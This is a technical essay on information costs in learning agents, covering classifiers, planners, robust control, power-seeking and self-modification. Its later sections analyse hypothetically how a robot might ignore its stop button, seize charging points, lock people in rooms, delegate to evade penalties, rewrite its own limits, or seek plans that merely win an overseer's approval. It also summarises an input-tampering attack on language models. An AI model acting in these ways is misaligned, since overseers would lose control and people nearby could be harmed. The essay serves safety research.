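Exploiting someone's blind spot requires predicting what they will miss, which people seem to find difficult. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which incentives changed subjects' accuracy considerably, but few subjects consistently understood even whether incentives would raise or lower other people's accuracy. Many ignored others' incentives altogether, both when predicting accuracy and when combining conflicting answers from several people. An opponent who knows the theory would have an advantage over these subjects.

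### Do trained classifiers behave as if learning were costly?

Machines are easier to test than people in one respect, because an experimenter has to guess what a person wants but can choose the *loss function* that a neural network's training minimises. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, used this control to run the same kind of test on CheXNeXt, a network that detects disease in chest X-rays. They trained it to recognise pneumonia with loss functions that put 70, 90 or 99% of the weight on errors about X-rays showing pneumonia and the rest on errors about other X-rays. For each weight, they trained the network 400 times and averaged the predictions for 112,120 images, of which about 1.3% had a pneumonia label.

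The network met the equivalent of the first condition. A loss function that puts 99% of the weight on pneumonia rewards overstating its probability, so if the true chance is one half, the best score to report is 0.99. The network's scores followed this pattern closely, so it used what it had learned nearly as well as its loss function allowed.

The results were inconsistent with fixed capacity (p = 0.001). Under fixed capacity, training finds the best of a fixed set of things to learn, so the network trained with a given loss function should have the lowest loss by that function. Instead, the network trained with 70% of the weight on pneumonia had the lowest loss by all three functions, once its scores had been adjusted to suit each one. The differences were tiny, at most about 0.4% of the loss.

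The data were consistent with costly learning. Swapping the 70% and 99% networks would lower one loss by about 0.00005 but raise the other by about 0.00012, so no improving cycle exists. Any other assignment of the three networks to the loss functions would have failed the test. However, the evidence is fragile, because the condition held exactly in only 53% of the samples when Caplin, Martin and Marx resampled the data.

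This network's training included no explicit penalty for using information. Caplin, Martin and Marx call the inferred costs "pseudo-costs" because they need not correspond to electricity, time or any other resource. They may instead arise because training algorithms tend to favour some solutions over others. A designer therefore can't infer from this result what would happen if an explicit penalty were added.

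*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a network when some errors are worse than others. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers often build that ratio into the training loss. The alternative is to train on an unweighted loss and adjust the scores afterwards. The unweighted network did better on pneumonia even by the 99-to-1 standard, at every stage of training and in every run. Weighted training also did worse in a standard image-classification task with a different type of network.

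Their explanation is that a loss function affects both what the network reports and how much the network gains by learning to tell cases apart. A heavy weight on pneumonia pushes every score upwards, which reduces the loss from missed cases but also reduces the gain from learning which patients are ill. The corridor robot looked harder when the penalty for a hazard rose, but a designer who puts more weight on dangerous cases to get the same effect from a trained network could get one that raises the alarm more often and is worse at detecting when an alarm is needed.

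### Language models

Tests on other machine-learning systems have mostly been easier to pass. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021) treats a collection of image classifiers as agents and tests whether any set of utilities and attention costs could explain their choices. The classifiers could fail this test, but leaving the utilities free gives them many more ways to pass. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024), Jain and Krishnamurthy take a similar approach to language models that classify hate speech and judge product quality. They report that individual models meet the conditions for rational inattention, but they also infer the utilities from the same choices. Caplin, Martin and Marx fixed the objective beforehand, so their test could have shown that the network was not pursuing it.

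The *attention* mechanism in a language model uses an exponential formula to assign weights to earlier words. In *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention*, Nguyen and Zhu (2026) prove that these weights maximise relevance plus a multiple of their entropy. They use this result to define an indicator of how concentrated the model's attention is. They then consider an attacker of limited strength who tampers with the model's numerical inputs without pushing the indicator past a threshold. Their safety measure is the largest change in the model's output, in KL divergence, that such an attacker can cause. They calculate it for two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M.

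The measure may be useful for comparing models, but it is not evidence that language models are rationally inattentive, because any weights this exponential formula produces maximise such an objective, whatever the model has learned. The formula also lacks the term for the agent's own habits, P(a), that allows a rationally inattentive agent to drop an option completely. It corresponds to a penalty for departing from a fixed default of equal weights, and it never gives any word a weight of exactly zero.

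A more direct approach is to offer a language model a reward. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Some prompts promised $0.50 for each correct answer, others said there was no payment, and a control prompt didn't mention money. Average accuracy was between 68.1 and 68.6% in every condition. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference either.

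Fixed capacity would explain the flat accuracy, but it is just as likely that the promise of money did not motivate the models. They never received the money, and nothing in the experiment made a correct answer benefit the models more. Belotti and colleagues go too far in concluding that language models have no effort to adjust and always work at their maximum. Some of the models they tested can reason for longer or shorter, and the experimenters had fixed that setting at "high".

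The theory has so far passed meaningful tests on people and a weaker one on a medical classifier, but its application to language models is still mostly an analogy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that whether language models choose consistently depends on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and warns against inferring a stable utility function from the results. A stronger test would copy the X-ray experiment by training the same language model several times with a fixed length penalty and different rewards for correct answers, then checking whether its accuracy ever falls as the reward rises.

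## Why planners that pay for information often choose cautious routes

People in the ball-counting experiments had to judge each screen as it came. A planner that makes many decisions in a row can also save attention through its early decisions, because they determine which ones it will face later. It may take a longer route that needs less looking and thinking. Methods that minimise information one decision at a time miss such routes, as van Dijk and Polani pointed out in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (2011). These methods reject a decision that needs more information now, even if it leads to a much less demanding part of the environment.

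### Charging for a whole sequence of decisions

The simplest extension subtracts a charge at every step. The agent chooses its policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\left[r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}\right].$$

The discount factor γ makes rewards count for less the later they come. On average, the logarithm equals the KL divergence of the agent's behaviour from its default policy, π0. If the default is the same in every state, the average penalty is at least λ times the mutual information between state and action, so the agent incurs a penalty if it reacts to its surroundings. *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Evans and Ganesh, 2024) uses this objective to simulate people in markets.

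Let Q(s,a) be the reward for taking action a in state s plus γ times the average value of the state that follows. The highest value the agent can achieve from s, after charges, is

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

and the policy that achieves it is

$$\pi(a|s)=\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}.$$

Researchers call this value "soft" because it smooths the maximum over actions. When λ is small, V(s) is close to the largest Q, and when λ is large, it is close to the average Q under the default. If the default gives every action equal probability, a state with several good actions has a higher soft value than a state with only one action that good. This also affects whether the agent keeps its options open.

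V appears on both sides of the formula, since Q depends on the values of later states. *Value iteration* solves it by starting from a guess and improving it in rounds. Suppose the hospital robot is at a fork, and its current guesses are −4 for the square on the left and −6 for the square on the right. Each step costs 1 and there is no discounting, so the two Qs are −5 and −7. If the robot turns either way equally often by default and λ is 2, the formula gives

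$$V=2\log\left(\tfrac12 e^{-2.5}+\tfrac12 e^{-3.5}\right)\approx-5.76,$$

and the robot turns left 73% of the time. With free information, it would always turn left and the fork would be worth −5. A full round repeats this calculation for every state. In the next round, the squares leading to the fork use −5.76 as its value, so the effort of choosing there makes the fork less attractive from a distance. After enough rounds, the planner avoids places where it would have to choose carefully.

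*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) proves that this procedure converges to a unique answer if γ is below 1. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, 66 rounds bring every value within 0.01 of the right answer.

### A narrow path and a wide one

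Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two paths, and each step costs 1. By default, it picks among four actions at random. The narrow path takes 10 steps, and on each step only one of the four actions is safe. Choosing it every time takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits a step, or 20 bits in all. The wide path takes 16 steps, but three of the four actions are safe on each step, so avoiding the fourth takes only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits a step, or about 6.6 bits in all.

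If each bit adds c to the total cost, the total is 10 + 20c for the narrow path and 16 + 6.6c for the wide one. These are equal when c is about 0.45 (λ = 0.65 per nat). The robot takes the short, narrow path when c is lower and the wide one when c is higher.

This result depends on the robot's default. If earlier training had given the robot a default that picks the right action on the narrow path nine times in ten, following that path would take only 1.5 bits. The robot would then choose it however large the penalty per bit.

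The calculation also assumes that the robot never makes a mistake, but the soft policy gives every action some probability unless the default rules it out. Suppose λ is 1 and a wrong action leaves the robot 5 worse off than a right one. The robot would then make at least one mistake on 18% of trips along the narrow path, compared with 3.5% along the wide path, which it prefers. If information were free, it would take the narrow path and make no mistakes. Part of its caution therefore only compensates for mistakes that the charge itself causes.

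The wide path improves safety when errors come from outside the planner. Suppose a wheel fault that the planner doesn't know about replaces one action in 20 with a random one. The robot with free information still takes the narrow path and goes wrong on 32% of trips. The robot with λ at 1 takes the wide path and goes wrong on 21%, including trips that fail because of its own mistakes. A designer who expects such faults might accept the extra mistakes that come with λ at 1, but a designer who has already eliminated the faults would gain nothing by accepting them.

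### Planners in grid worlds

Researchers have mostly studied these effects in *grid worlds*, simulated floors of square tiles that an agent crosses one tile at a time. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, write that agents generally trade shorter but more complicated routes for longer ones that are simpler and safer. They explain that Info-RL, a method introduced by Rubin, Shamir and Tishby, penalizes KL divergence from a default that picks every action equally often, as in the two-path example. A talk on Info-RL, *Future Information Minimization as PAC Bayes regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, presents the trade-off between reward and information as a reason for agents to act partly at random, and connects this trade-off to robustness when rewards are uncertain.

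Archer and colleagues object that a uniform default overstates the effort some tasks require. If the goal is always somewhere to the north or east, half the actions are never relevant, but Info-RL still penalises the agent for ruling them out. They instead use the agent's own average behaviour as the default, much as mutual information does. An agent that always repeats one action then incurs no penalty. They compare such an agent to a traveller who follows a compass bearing without checking the surroundings.

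With this change, the robot in the two-path example is no longer cautious if the narrow path is straight. The only safe action is then "forward" on every step, so the robot can follow the path out of habit. The information cost falls from 20 bits to zero, and the robot takes the narrow path at any λ. This version of the cost makes the robot avoid winding paths rather than narrow ones, so it would walk along a straight cliff edge without looking.

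People's defaults come from experience. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* (Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that trained people to follow a set route through a virtual maze, then asked some to reach various goals however they liked and others to find new shortcuts. The researchers modeled the choices with Info-RL and concluded that people account for the mental effort of finding a shortcut.

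Grau-Moya and colleagues tested a planner on a map with narrow and broad corridors. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 1 for falling into a hole, and a penalty of 0.01 for each ordinary step. After reaching the goal or falling, it went back to the start. The map also had "chance tiles", which pushed the agent to a neighbouring tile with probabilities it didn't know. The researchers varied the penalty for departing from a uniform default and the agent's attitude to the unknown probabilities. An optimistic agent shifted its beliefs about chance tiles towards the best case, and a pessimistic one towards the worst.

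| Price of information (λ) | Attitude to unknown tiles | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Pessimistic | Broad corridor without chance tiles |
| 0.33 | Optimistic | Broad corridor with chance tiles |
| 0.09 | Pessimistic | Narrow corridor without chance tiles |
| 0.09 | Optimistic | Narrow corridor with chance tiles |

The higher penalty for leaving the default made the agent choose a broad corridor, where random actions were less likely to put it in a hole. Whether it avoided tiles whose behaviour it didn't know depended on the other setting. When Grau-Moya and colleagues let the agent learn about the chance tiles as it went, a higher penalty made it act more randomly, so it explored more but sometimes got lower rewards in the long run. An engineer who wants a robot to avoid unfamiliar machinery therefore needs to make it pessimistic about the unknown, which a penalty for leaving the default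 won't do.

This kind of penalty applies to the agent's decisions but not to surprises in its environment. *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* develops a broader measure, information-to-go, which, as Archer and colleagues explain, also counts the information in the environment's responses. An agent penalized on information-to-go has a reason to avoid surprising places even where its own choice is easy.

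### Robust Predictable Control

Grid worlds are small enough to solve exactly. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, applied the idea to simulated robots and cars, whose policies are neural networks that learn from experience. They imposed a budget on how much information the agent takes in:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[I(s_{1:\infty};z_{1:\infty})\right]\le C.$$

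Here s stands for the states the agent encounters, and z for its internal representations of them. The agent's policy can use only z. Because the mutual information covers whole sequences, what the agent could have predicted from the previous step doesn't count against its budget.

Three networks learn together. An *encoder* φ turns each observation into a representation, a *predictor* m forecasts the next representation from the current one and the action, and a policy picks the action. Training adjusts λ until the agent keeps to its budget, and the reward for each step becomes

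$$r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\left[\log m(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t)-\log\phi(z_{t+1}|s_{t+1})\right].$$

Suppose a car's encoder, given a camera image, has a 0.8 probability of representing the car ahead as braking, and does so. The penalty is log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits if the predictor had given that representation a probability of 0.1, and zero if it had given 0.8. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a "refund" on predicted bits. The prediction takes the place of the default policy, and the average penalty is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over representations given the image and the distribution the agent predicted.

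The agent can therefore reduce the penalty by making better predictions or by going where observations are easy to predict. Both seem to help. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, the method earned a return of 3,562 with only 0.3 bits per observation. With the same limit, a network with memory earned 1,978, and methods that compressed each observation separately earned about 530. On a different task with this limit, the agent used only 2 of the 50 numbers available for its representation. It also used more bits on observations that were more valuable for future reward, as the theory of rational inattention predicts.

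The most direct evidence about caution comes from two driving simulations that rewarded the agent for driving along a road as fast as possible. In one, the car could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. Cars with tighter information budgets overtook less often, because overtaking requires detailed information about where the other cars are. In the other, the car had to stay in its lane. The agent used more bits when it was within 15 metres of another car, and with a tight budget it stayed more than 30 metres behind.

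The reward in the single-lane task strengthens the evidence, because Eysenbach and colleagues deliberately encouraged aggressive driving by making the reward proportional to the tenth power of the distance travelled. Driving 10% farther earned about 2.6 times as much, yet the car with a tight budget still kept its distance. The overtaking task is weaker evidence. The agent often crashed at first, so they added a penalty of 50 for a crash, and evidently it needed that penalty to drive sensibly. They also measured overtaking and following distance instead of accident rates, so it's unclear how much safer the cautious cars were.

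Their robustness tests changed the robots' circumstances after training:

- **Missing observations.** When sensors failed at random, the agent substituted its own predictions. It did about as well as other methods with every observation available, and better when many were missing.
- **Deliberate interference.** An adversary made small changes to the state of a four-legged robot or to its observations. Agents with tight budgets lost less reward. Under attack, robots that used 3 or more bits flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright.
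- **Different physics.** The agents coped better than uncompressed ones with heavier bodies and slippery floors. Eysenbach and colleagues used larger changes than earlier researchers had, because ordinary agents already coped with small ones.

Eysenbach and colleagues claim only "a modicum of robustness", and don't argue that compression is the best way to get it. They prove that an agent that stops observing loses at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $C$ is the agent's information budget for the whole episode. But with a budget of 2 nats this limit equals $R_{\max}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The Walker agent, at 0.3 bits per observation, uses that much in about ten observations, so the evidence for its robustness comes from the experiments.

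The main limitation they acknowledge is that agents using few bits of information often earn less reward on their training tasks, which they think is probably unavoidable.

### What later comparisons found

Later work has clarified how much reward Robust Predictable Control gives up. You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and with their own method on six simulated robots. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

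| Task | SAC | Robust Predictable Control | You and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 humanoid, walking | 85 | 26 | 137 |
| Hopper, standing | 683 | 568 | 920 |
| Walker, walking | 962 | 940 | 972 |
| Cheetah, running | 811 | 772 | 842 |
| Humanoid, walking | 317 | 53 | 479 |
| Quadruped, walking | 738 | 842 | 918 |

Robust Predictable Control scored lower than SAC on five of the six tasks, but the difference was clear only for the two humanoids, where its reward was 69% and 83% lower. The humanoids have the most joints to control, so a tight limit on information may suit them least. These results come from You et al., who were promoting a rival method, and Robust Predictable Control might have done better with a different information budget.

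Robust Predictable Control lost a smaller share of its score under disturbance than SAC. When the robots became 50% heavier, it kept 79% of its normal score and SAC kept 73%. Under the heaviest sensor noise, the figures were 80% and 78%. But its normal scores were lower, and a smaller relative loss doesn't help if the robot still fails more often. Under moderate sensor noise, its average score relative to the best method on each task was 0.57, compared with 0.72 for SAC.

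SAC also has an information penalty, because it rewards an agent for keeping its actions random, which amounts to penalizing departures from a uniform default. Comparisons with SAC therefore show the effect of replacing one kind of penalty with another, and probably understate how much the planner differs from an agent with no information penalty.

You and colleagues' own method beat SAC on all six tasks and was more robust in most tests, but it does not penalise observation. It rewards actions that a separate network can predict from the previous action and the agent's representations of the states before and after. An agent could use every detail of its surroundings without penalty, as long as it reacted to them consistently. The method's success is therefore evidence for the value of regular behaviour, such as a steady gait, but provides little evidence on whether limiting observation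 helps. You and colleagues also expect the method to do badly in tasks such as poker, where being predictable is a weakness.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested how robust random actions make an agent. They trained agents to cross an empty grid, then added obstacles. Agents rewarded for random actions coped well with small scattered obstacles, but not with a large wall across part of the grid, because they had learned to vary their steps along only one main route. Agents also rewarded for visiting a variety of places did much better against the wall because they had learned several routes. Similarly, choosing the wide path in the two-path example doesn't protect an agent if someone closes that path.

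Ashlag and colleagues also prove that no setting of such a bonus guarantees caution about rare, severe losses. Their proof uses a choice between a safe option and a gamble with nearly the same average reward. Suppose one corridor is always worth 10, and another is worth 20.19 on 99% of trips and −1,000 on the rest, or about 9.99 on average. With free information, the robot always takes the safe corridor. At λ = 1 with an even default, the difference in averages barely affects its choice, so it takes the gamble almost half the time and suffers the large loss on about one trip in 200. The loss can be made arbitrarily large by raising the gamble's usual reward enough to keep the averages close.

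The theorem shows that neither agent considers how spread out the outcomes are. It doesn't show that information costs usually make agents take more risks. If the gamble were worth 10.01 on average, the robot with free information would take it every time, and the one with an information cost would take it only about half the time. Robust Predictable Control wouldn't necessarily avoid the gamble either, because the agent doesn't need to encode a loss it can do nothing about.

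### Hard to predict is not the same as harmful

The driving results suggest that saving information makes an agent safer, but this holds only under certain conditions. A car that follows closely must keep track of when the driver ahead will brake. Braking is hard to predict, and failing to notice it causes a crash that the reward penalises. Keeping a distance reduces the information the car must process, and in this case it also reduces the danger to the other driver.

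The route that needs the least information is not always the safest. Suppose the hospital robot can take either a busy corridor, with 10 steps at 2 bits each because staff keep stepping into its way, or a ward of sleeping patients, with 12 steps at 0.42 bits each because nobody there moves. Its motor wakes the patients every time, but the designer left this out of the reward. With no charge for information, the robot takes the corridor because it is shorter. Once the charge exceeds about 0.13 steps per bit, it goes through the ward. The charge therefore leads the robot to wake the patients, and waking them adds nothing to the charge because it is perfectly predictable.

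If the designer adds a penalty of 10 for waking the patients, the robot stays out of the ward until the price of information reaches about 0.80 per bit. Above that, the price outweighs the penalty and the robot enters the ward. A designer who raises the price to make a robot more careful around people may therefore also have to raise the penalties for predictable harms.

Instead of avoiding unpredictable places, the agent may also be able to make them predictable. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes that agents which can't stop interacting with the world, and which face costs for acting, remembering and revising their policies, will tend towards better prediction and "selective control". This hypothesis still needs testing, but the mechanism is plausible. If people keep coming out of side rooms into the robot's corridor, the robot could take another route or, if it can operate the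 doors, lock the people in.

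## Whether information costs reduce power-seeking

A penalty on information processing can either increase or reduce power-seeking. It can give a robot reason to lock a door to keep its corridor predictable, which also gives the robot some power over the people behind the door. But it can also make power less attractive, because acquiring power often takes unusual and carefully chosen actions. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the agent's default policy and on whether the agent can avoid the penalty.

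### Why so many goals favour staying alive

The best-known mathematical argument that agents seek power works by counting goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. The agent can move left into a ghost and die, or move right and then reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that death, cherry and apple are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent, in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is best in the other four.

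In any order where death is best, swapping death's value with the cherry's makes survival best, and so does swapping it with the apple's. These swaps never produce the same order twice, so at least twice as many orders favour survival as favour death.

Turner and Tadepalli generalize this in a theorem. A decision procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if n different swaps each turn any goal that favours the first set into a goal that favours the second, without ever producing the same goal twice. At least n times as many rearrangements of a goal then favour the second set as favour the first. If staying alive led to 500 outcomes instead of two, at least 500 times as many rearrangements would favour staying alive.

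The theorem doesn't require the agent to choose well. It covers agents that pick the worst outcome, agents that pick at random among outcomes that are good enough, and agents that draw a few outcomes at random and take the best. It also covers agents that select each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where u is the outcome's utility and T is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is. It doesn't cover an agent that does the same thing whatever its goal is.

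The noisy chooser is the same as an agent that is penalized for leaving its default, if the default gives every outcome equal probability and the penalty weight λ equals T. So the theorem already applies to one kind of agent with an information cost.

### The default policy decides the answer

At λ = 5, the noisy chooser survives 33% of the time if death is worth 10, 76% if it is worth 5 and 91% if it is worth 0. The average is two-thirds, as it is at every other λ, because neither the default nor the six orders favour any of the three outcomes. Each outcome therefore has an average probability of one-third, and the agent survives in two of them. A higher λ makes the agent pursue any particular goal less reliably, but it doesn't make survival less likely on average over the goals.

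The grid-world planners had a different default, which chose uniformly among the moves available at each step. In Pac-Man, such a default moves left half the time, so it gives death a probability of one-half and each fruit one-quarter. At λ = 5, the average chance of survival drops to 55%, and it tends to 50% as λ grows. A designer could go further and choose a default that gives death a probability of 99% and splits the remaining 1% equally between the fruits.

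| Price of information (λ) | Default uniform over outcomes | Default uniform over moves | Default accepts death 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 66% | 47% |
| 2 | 67% | 63% | 17% |
| 5 | 67% | 55% | 2% |
| 20 | 67% | 50% | 1% |

The table gives the chance of survival, averaged over the six orders. Raising λ leaves this chance unchanged in one column and reduces it almost to zero in another. The information cost does not inherently reduce power-seeking, because it pulls the agent towards its default behaviour, which may or may not include accepting being switched off.

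The gap widens when survival leads to more outcomes. With 100 such outcomes, an agent following a default that is uniform over outcomes would survive 99% of the time, but one following a default that is uniform over first moves would still survive only half the time.

Turner and Tadepalli's result for noisy choosers doesn't cover the last two columns, because it requires choices to depend only on how good the outcomes are. A default that favours some outcomes for other reasons breaks this condition, and the conclusion can then fail. For example, if the values are 10, 9 and 0 instead of 10, 5 and 0, an agent with λ = 5 and a default uniform over moves is more likely to die than to survive in four of the six orders.

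Defaults learned by imitating people need particular care. People usually protect themselves and often try to gain influence, so a default copied from their behaviour would probably include some of those habits. A penalty for departing from the default would then preserve them.

The form of the charge also affects how much an agent gains by avoiding shutdown. Soft actor-critic, the standard learning algorithm from the earlier comparisons, adds λ times the randomness (entropy) of the agent's actions to its reward. An agent with four moves can earn up to 1.39λ per step by moving at random, but it earns nothing after shutdown. Surviving for 100 steps is therefore worth up to 139λ from the entropy bonus alone. A KL charge creates no such bonus, because it is zero when the agent acts by default. The two are interchangeable only if the number of moves and the episode length are fixed, and shutdown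 changes both.

Under a charge on mutual information, an agent that always resists shutdown incurs no charge, because its behaviour doesn't depend on anything it observes. An agent that obeys does incur one, because it has to notice whether anyone has told it to stop. Suppose that continuing is worth 1 to the hospital robot if nobody has pressed its stop button and −10 if somebody has, while stopping is worth 0. These are the payoffs from the hazardous corridor, so at λ = 5 the robot never checks the button if people press it less than 2.8% of the time. It would then keep going even after someone pressed the button, despite having no interest in its own survival.

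### A rare act incurs its charge only once

Seizing power is usually something an agent wouldn't do by default, which gives a KL charge its best chance of preventing it. Let q be the default probability of some act. The agent becomes more likely than not to take it once its advantage over the alternative exceeds

$$\lambda\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If q is one in a million and λ is 1, the advantage must exceed about 13.8. This strongly deters acts with a small, temporary benefit.

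However, power tends to have lasting benefits. Suppose the robot can take over every charging point in the hospital with a single command, and that doing so earns it an extra 0.14 per step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, this gain is worth 99 × 0.14, or about 13.9, which is just enough. With a discount factor of 0.999, an extra 0.014 per step would be enough.

Making the act rarer in the default helps little, because the penalty grows only logarithmically as q falls. Lowering q from one in a million to one in a trillion raises the required advantage only from 13.8 to 27.6. With q at one in a million, raising λ from 1 to 10 raises the required advantage to 138, but it also multiplies the penalty on every useful departure from the default by ten.

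The information cost is better at deterring power-seeking that requires many unlikely acts. If taking over the charging points required 20 acts, each with a default probability of one in a million, the total cost would be about 276, and the robot would need to gain about 2.8 per step to offset it. If the robot also had to defend the charging points with another such act at every step, the cost would recur for as long as the benefit did. A designer can therefore strengthen this deterrent by ensuring that no single command gives lasting control.

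Even below the threshold, with an advantage of 10, the robot takes over the charging points on 2.2% of the occasions when it could. If the advantage stays the same, it has an even chance of doing so at least once in 32 occasions. This matters more for irreversible acts than for ordinary mistakes, because the robot has to choose an irreversible act only once for the effects to last.

A default probability of exactly zero would rule out the act, however large its advantage. But the designer would have to think of the act in advance, and the robot might reach the same result through other acts that the default allows.

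A KL penalty depends on how unlikely the agent's behaviour is by default, whatever its effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) develops a penalty on effects, called attainable utility preservation. The agent is rewarded for its task but penalised for changing its ability to achieve other goals, which the designer can generate at random. This produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds and in more complex environments derived from Conway's Game of Life. A robot that took every charging point would greatly change what it could achieve, so this penalty would apply however probable the act was by default. For a designer mainly worried about power, attainable utility preservation therefore measures the problem more directly than a KL penalty does.

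### Why a charge makes extra capacity worth having

An information cost also gives an agent a reason to acquire power, because power can include the means to avoid the cost. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different goals would all want more resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* formalizes this argument by defining an agent's power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. A general-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing capacity may expand this set in every direction, so any agent that cares about outcomes at all would be better off with it.

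The same paper shows that free information never shrinks the set, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. This guarantee no longer holds when information has a cost, and the agent will sometimes choose not to gather it. The cost therefore weakens the agent's motive to gather information, but can strengthen its motive to acquire whatever lowers that cost.

The hazardous corridor shows how strong this second motive can be. When one corridor in ten has a hazard and λ is 5, the robot uses 0.043 nats per trip and earns 0.20 after information costs. If λ fell to 4, it would earn 0.25. A small cut in λ raises an agent's earnings by the size of the cut times the amount of information it uses. A larger cut raises them by somewhat more than that, because the agent then uses more information. A free and perfect sensor would raise the robot's earnings to 0.90 per trip, a gain of about 700 over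 1,000 trips, and the robot would give up almost any smaller amount of reward to get it. A robot whose information was free from the start would have no use for the sensor.

A budget has a similar effect. Suppose the robot may use at most 0.043 nats per trip. This limit is equivalent to a price of 5 per nat, so another 0.01 nats would raise its expected reward by just under 0.05 per trip. Extra capacity is less valuable under a looser budget and has no value if the budget never binds. A penalty applied only during training gives the agent no direct reason to acquire capacity afterwards.

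The charge reduces the value of staying switched on. Each future trip is worth 0.90 to the robot without the charge but only 0.20 at λ = 5, so the robot would give up less to avoid being switched off. Above a λ of about 51, it stops at every corridor and earns nothing, so it loses nothing by being shut down, which makes it safe but useless. At λ = 5, the free sensor would restore the full 0.70 per trip that the charge removes. The charge therefore gives the robot less reason to stay on if it has no way to get information at a lower charge. Otherwise, staying on and having the sensor are together worth as much as staying on was without the charge.

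Whether a robot can lower its information costs depends on where they come from. If each observation drains the battery, a more efficient camera solves the problem. If the robot's goal includes a penalty for using information, a new camera doesn't help, because every nat of information that affects its actions is still penalized. The robot also wouldn't want to remove the penalty, because using more information in future would still count against its present goal.

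The robot could avoid even this kind of penalty by delegating. It could send every delivery to a second robot, whose observations and actions the penalty doesn't cover. Its own behaviour would then be the same on every trip and would carry no information, however closely the second robot studied the corridors. To prevent this, the designer has to penalize information used by anything that acts on the robot's behalf. An agent that can buy computing time or start copies of itself has many ways to delegate.

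### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent might also change its own program, so a limit on its abilities might not last. Omohundro argued that a rational agent would preserve its goals, since a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. Everitt and colleagues (2016) proved a version of this for perfect maximisers that evaluate the future by their current goals.

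Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the result doesn't survive small errors in choosing. At every step, their agent picks an action and also the policy it will use at the next step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and γ is the discount factor. At the outset, the agent's expected reward falls short of the best achievable by at most ε. A loss of δ at step t counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the outset, so the agent can rewrite itself in a way that eventually loses as much as

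$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

without ever having violated its initial standard. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss doubles every 69 steps. After a little over 900 steps it reaches 100, which is everything the agent could still have earned.

Errors in knowledge are much less dangerous in this model than errors in choice. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 out of 100, no matter how long it runs or how often it rewrites itself. This is because it never makes a change that looks bad by its own slightly mistaken standards, as an agent that chooses imperfectly can.

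An agent with information costs chooses imperfectly, so this worst case may apply to it. With λ at 0.001, four equally likely default actions and γ at 0.99, its reward can be up to 0.14 below the best achievable. But Tětek and colleagues prove only what could happen in the worst case. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that people never correct it, and their model specifies only the maximum size of the agent's errors. They suggest Ortega and colleagues' information-theoretic model for future work, because its errors are random and the analysis could give quite different results.

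If an agent's default behavior leaves its own program unchanged, each rewrite of that program incurs an information cost. But a rewrite, like taking over the charging points, is a single act with lasting effects. An agent that is harmless only because a real limit on its computation makes it clumsy would benefit lastingly from removing that limit.

### Limiting what an agent can work out about people

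A more selective approach would leave the agent free to think about its task but prevent it from working out how to manipulate the people in charge of it. The designer would have to restrict both the agent's observations and its *logical information*, which is what it learns by computing, because an agent with enough computing power could infer a great deal about people from very little data.

Suppose an overseer program examines every computation before the hospital robot can run it. The overseer blocks any computation whose result would help a good predictor forecast what the robot's technician will say. The reasoning is that if the overseer can't predict the technician from the results it has allowed, the robot can't either, because the overseer is the better predictor.

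A basic difficulty with this scheme is that the robot must learn what the technician would accept in order to search for useful plans, since a plan is useful to the technician only if the technician would want it. The overseer couldn't block all such learning without also blocking the useful work, but allowing it would let the robot search for plans that merely win approval.

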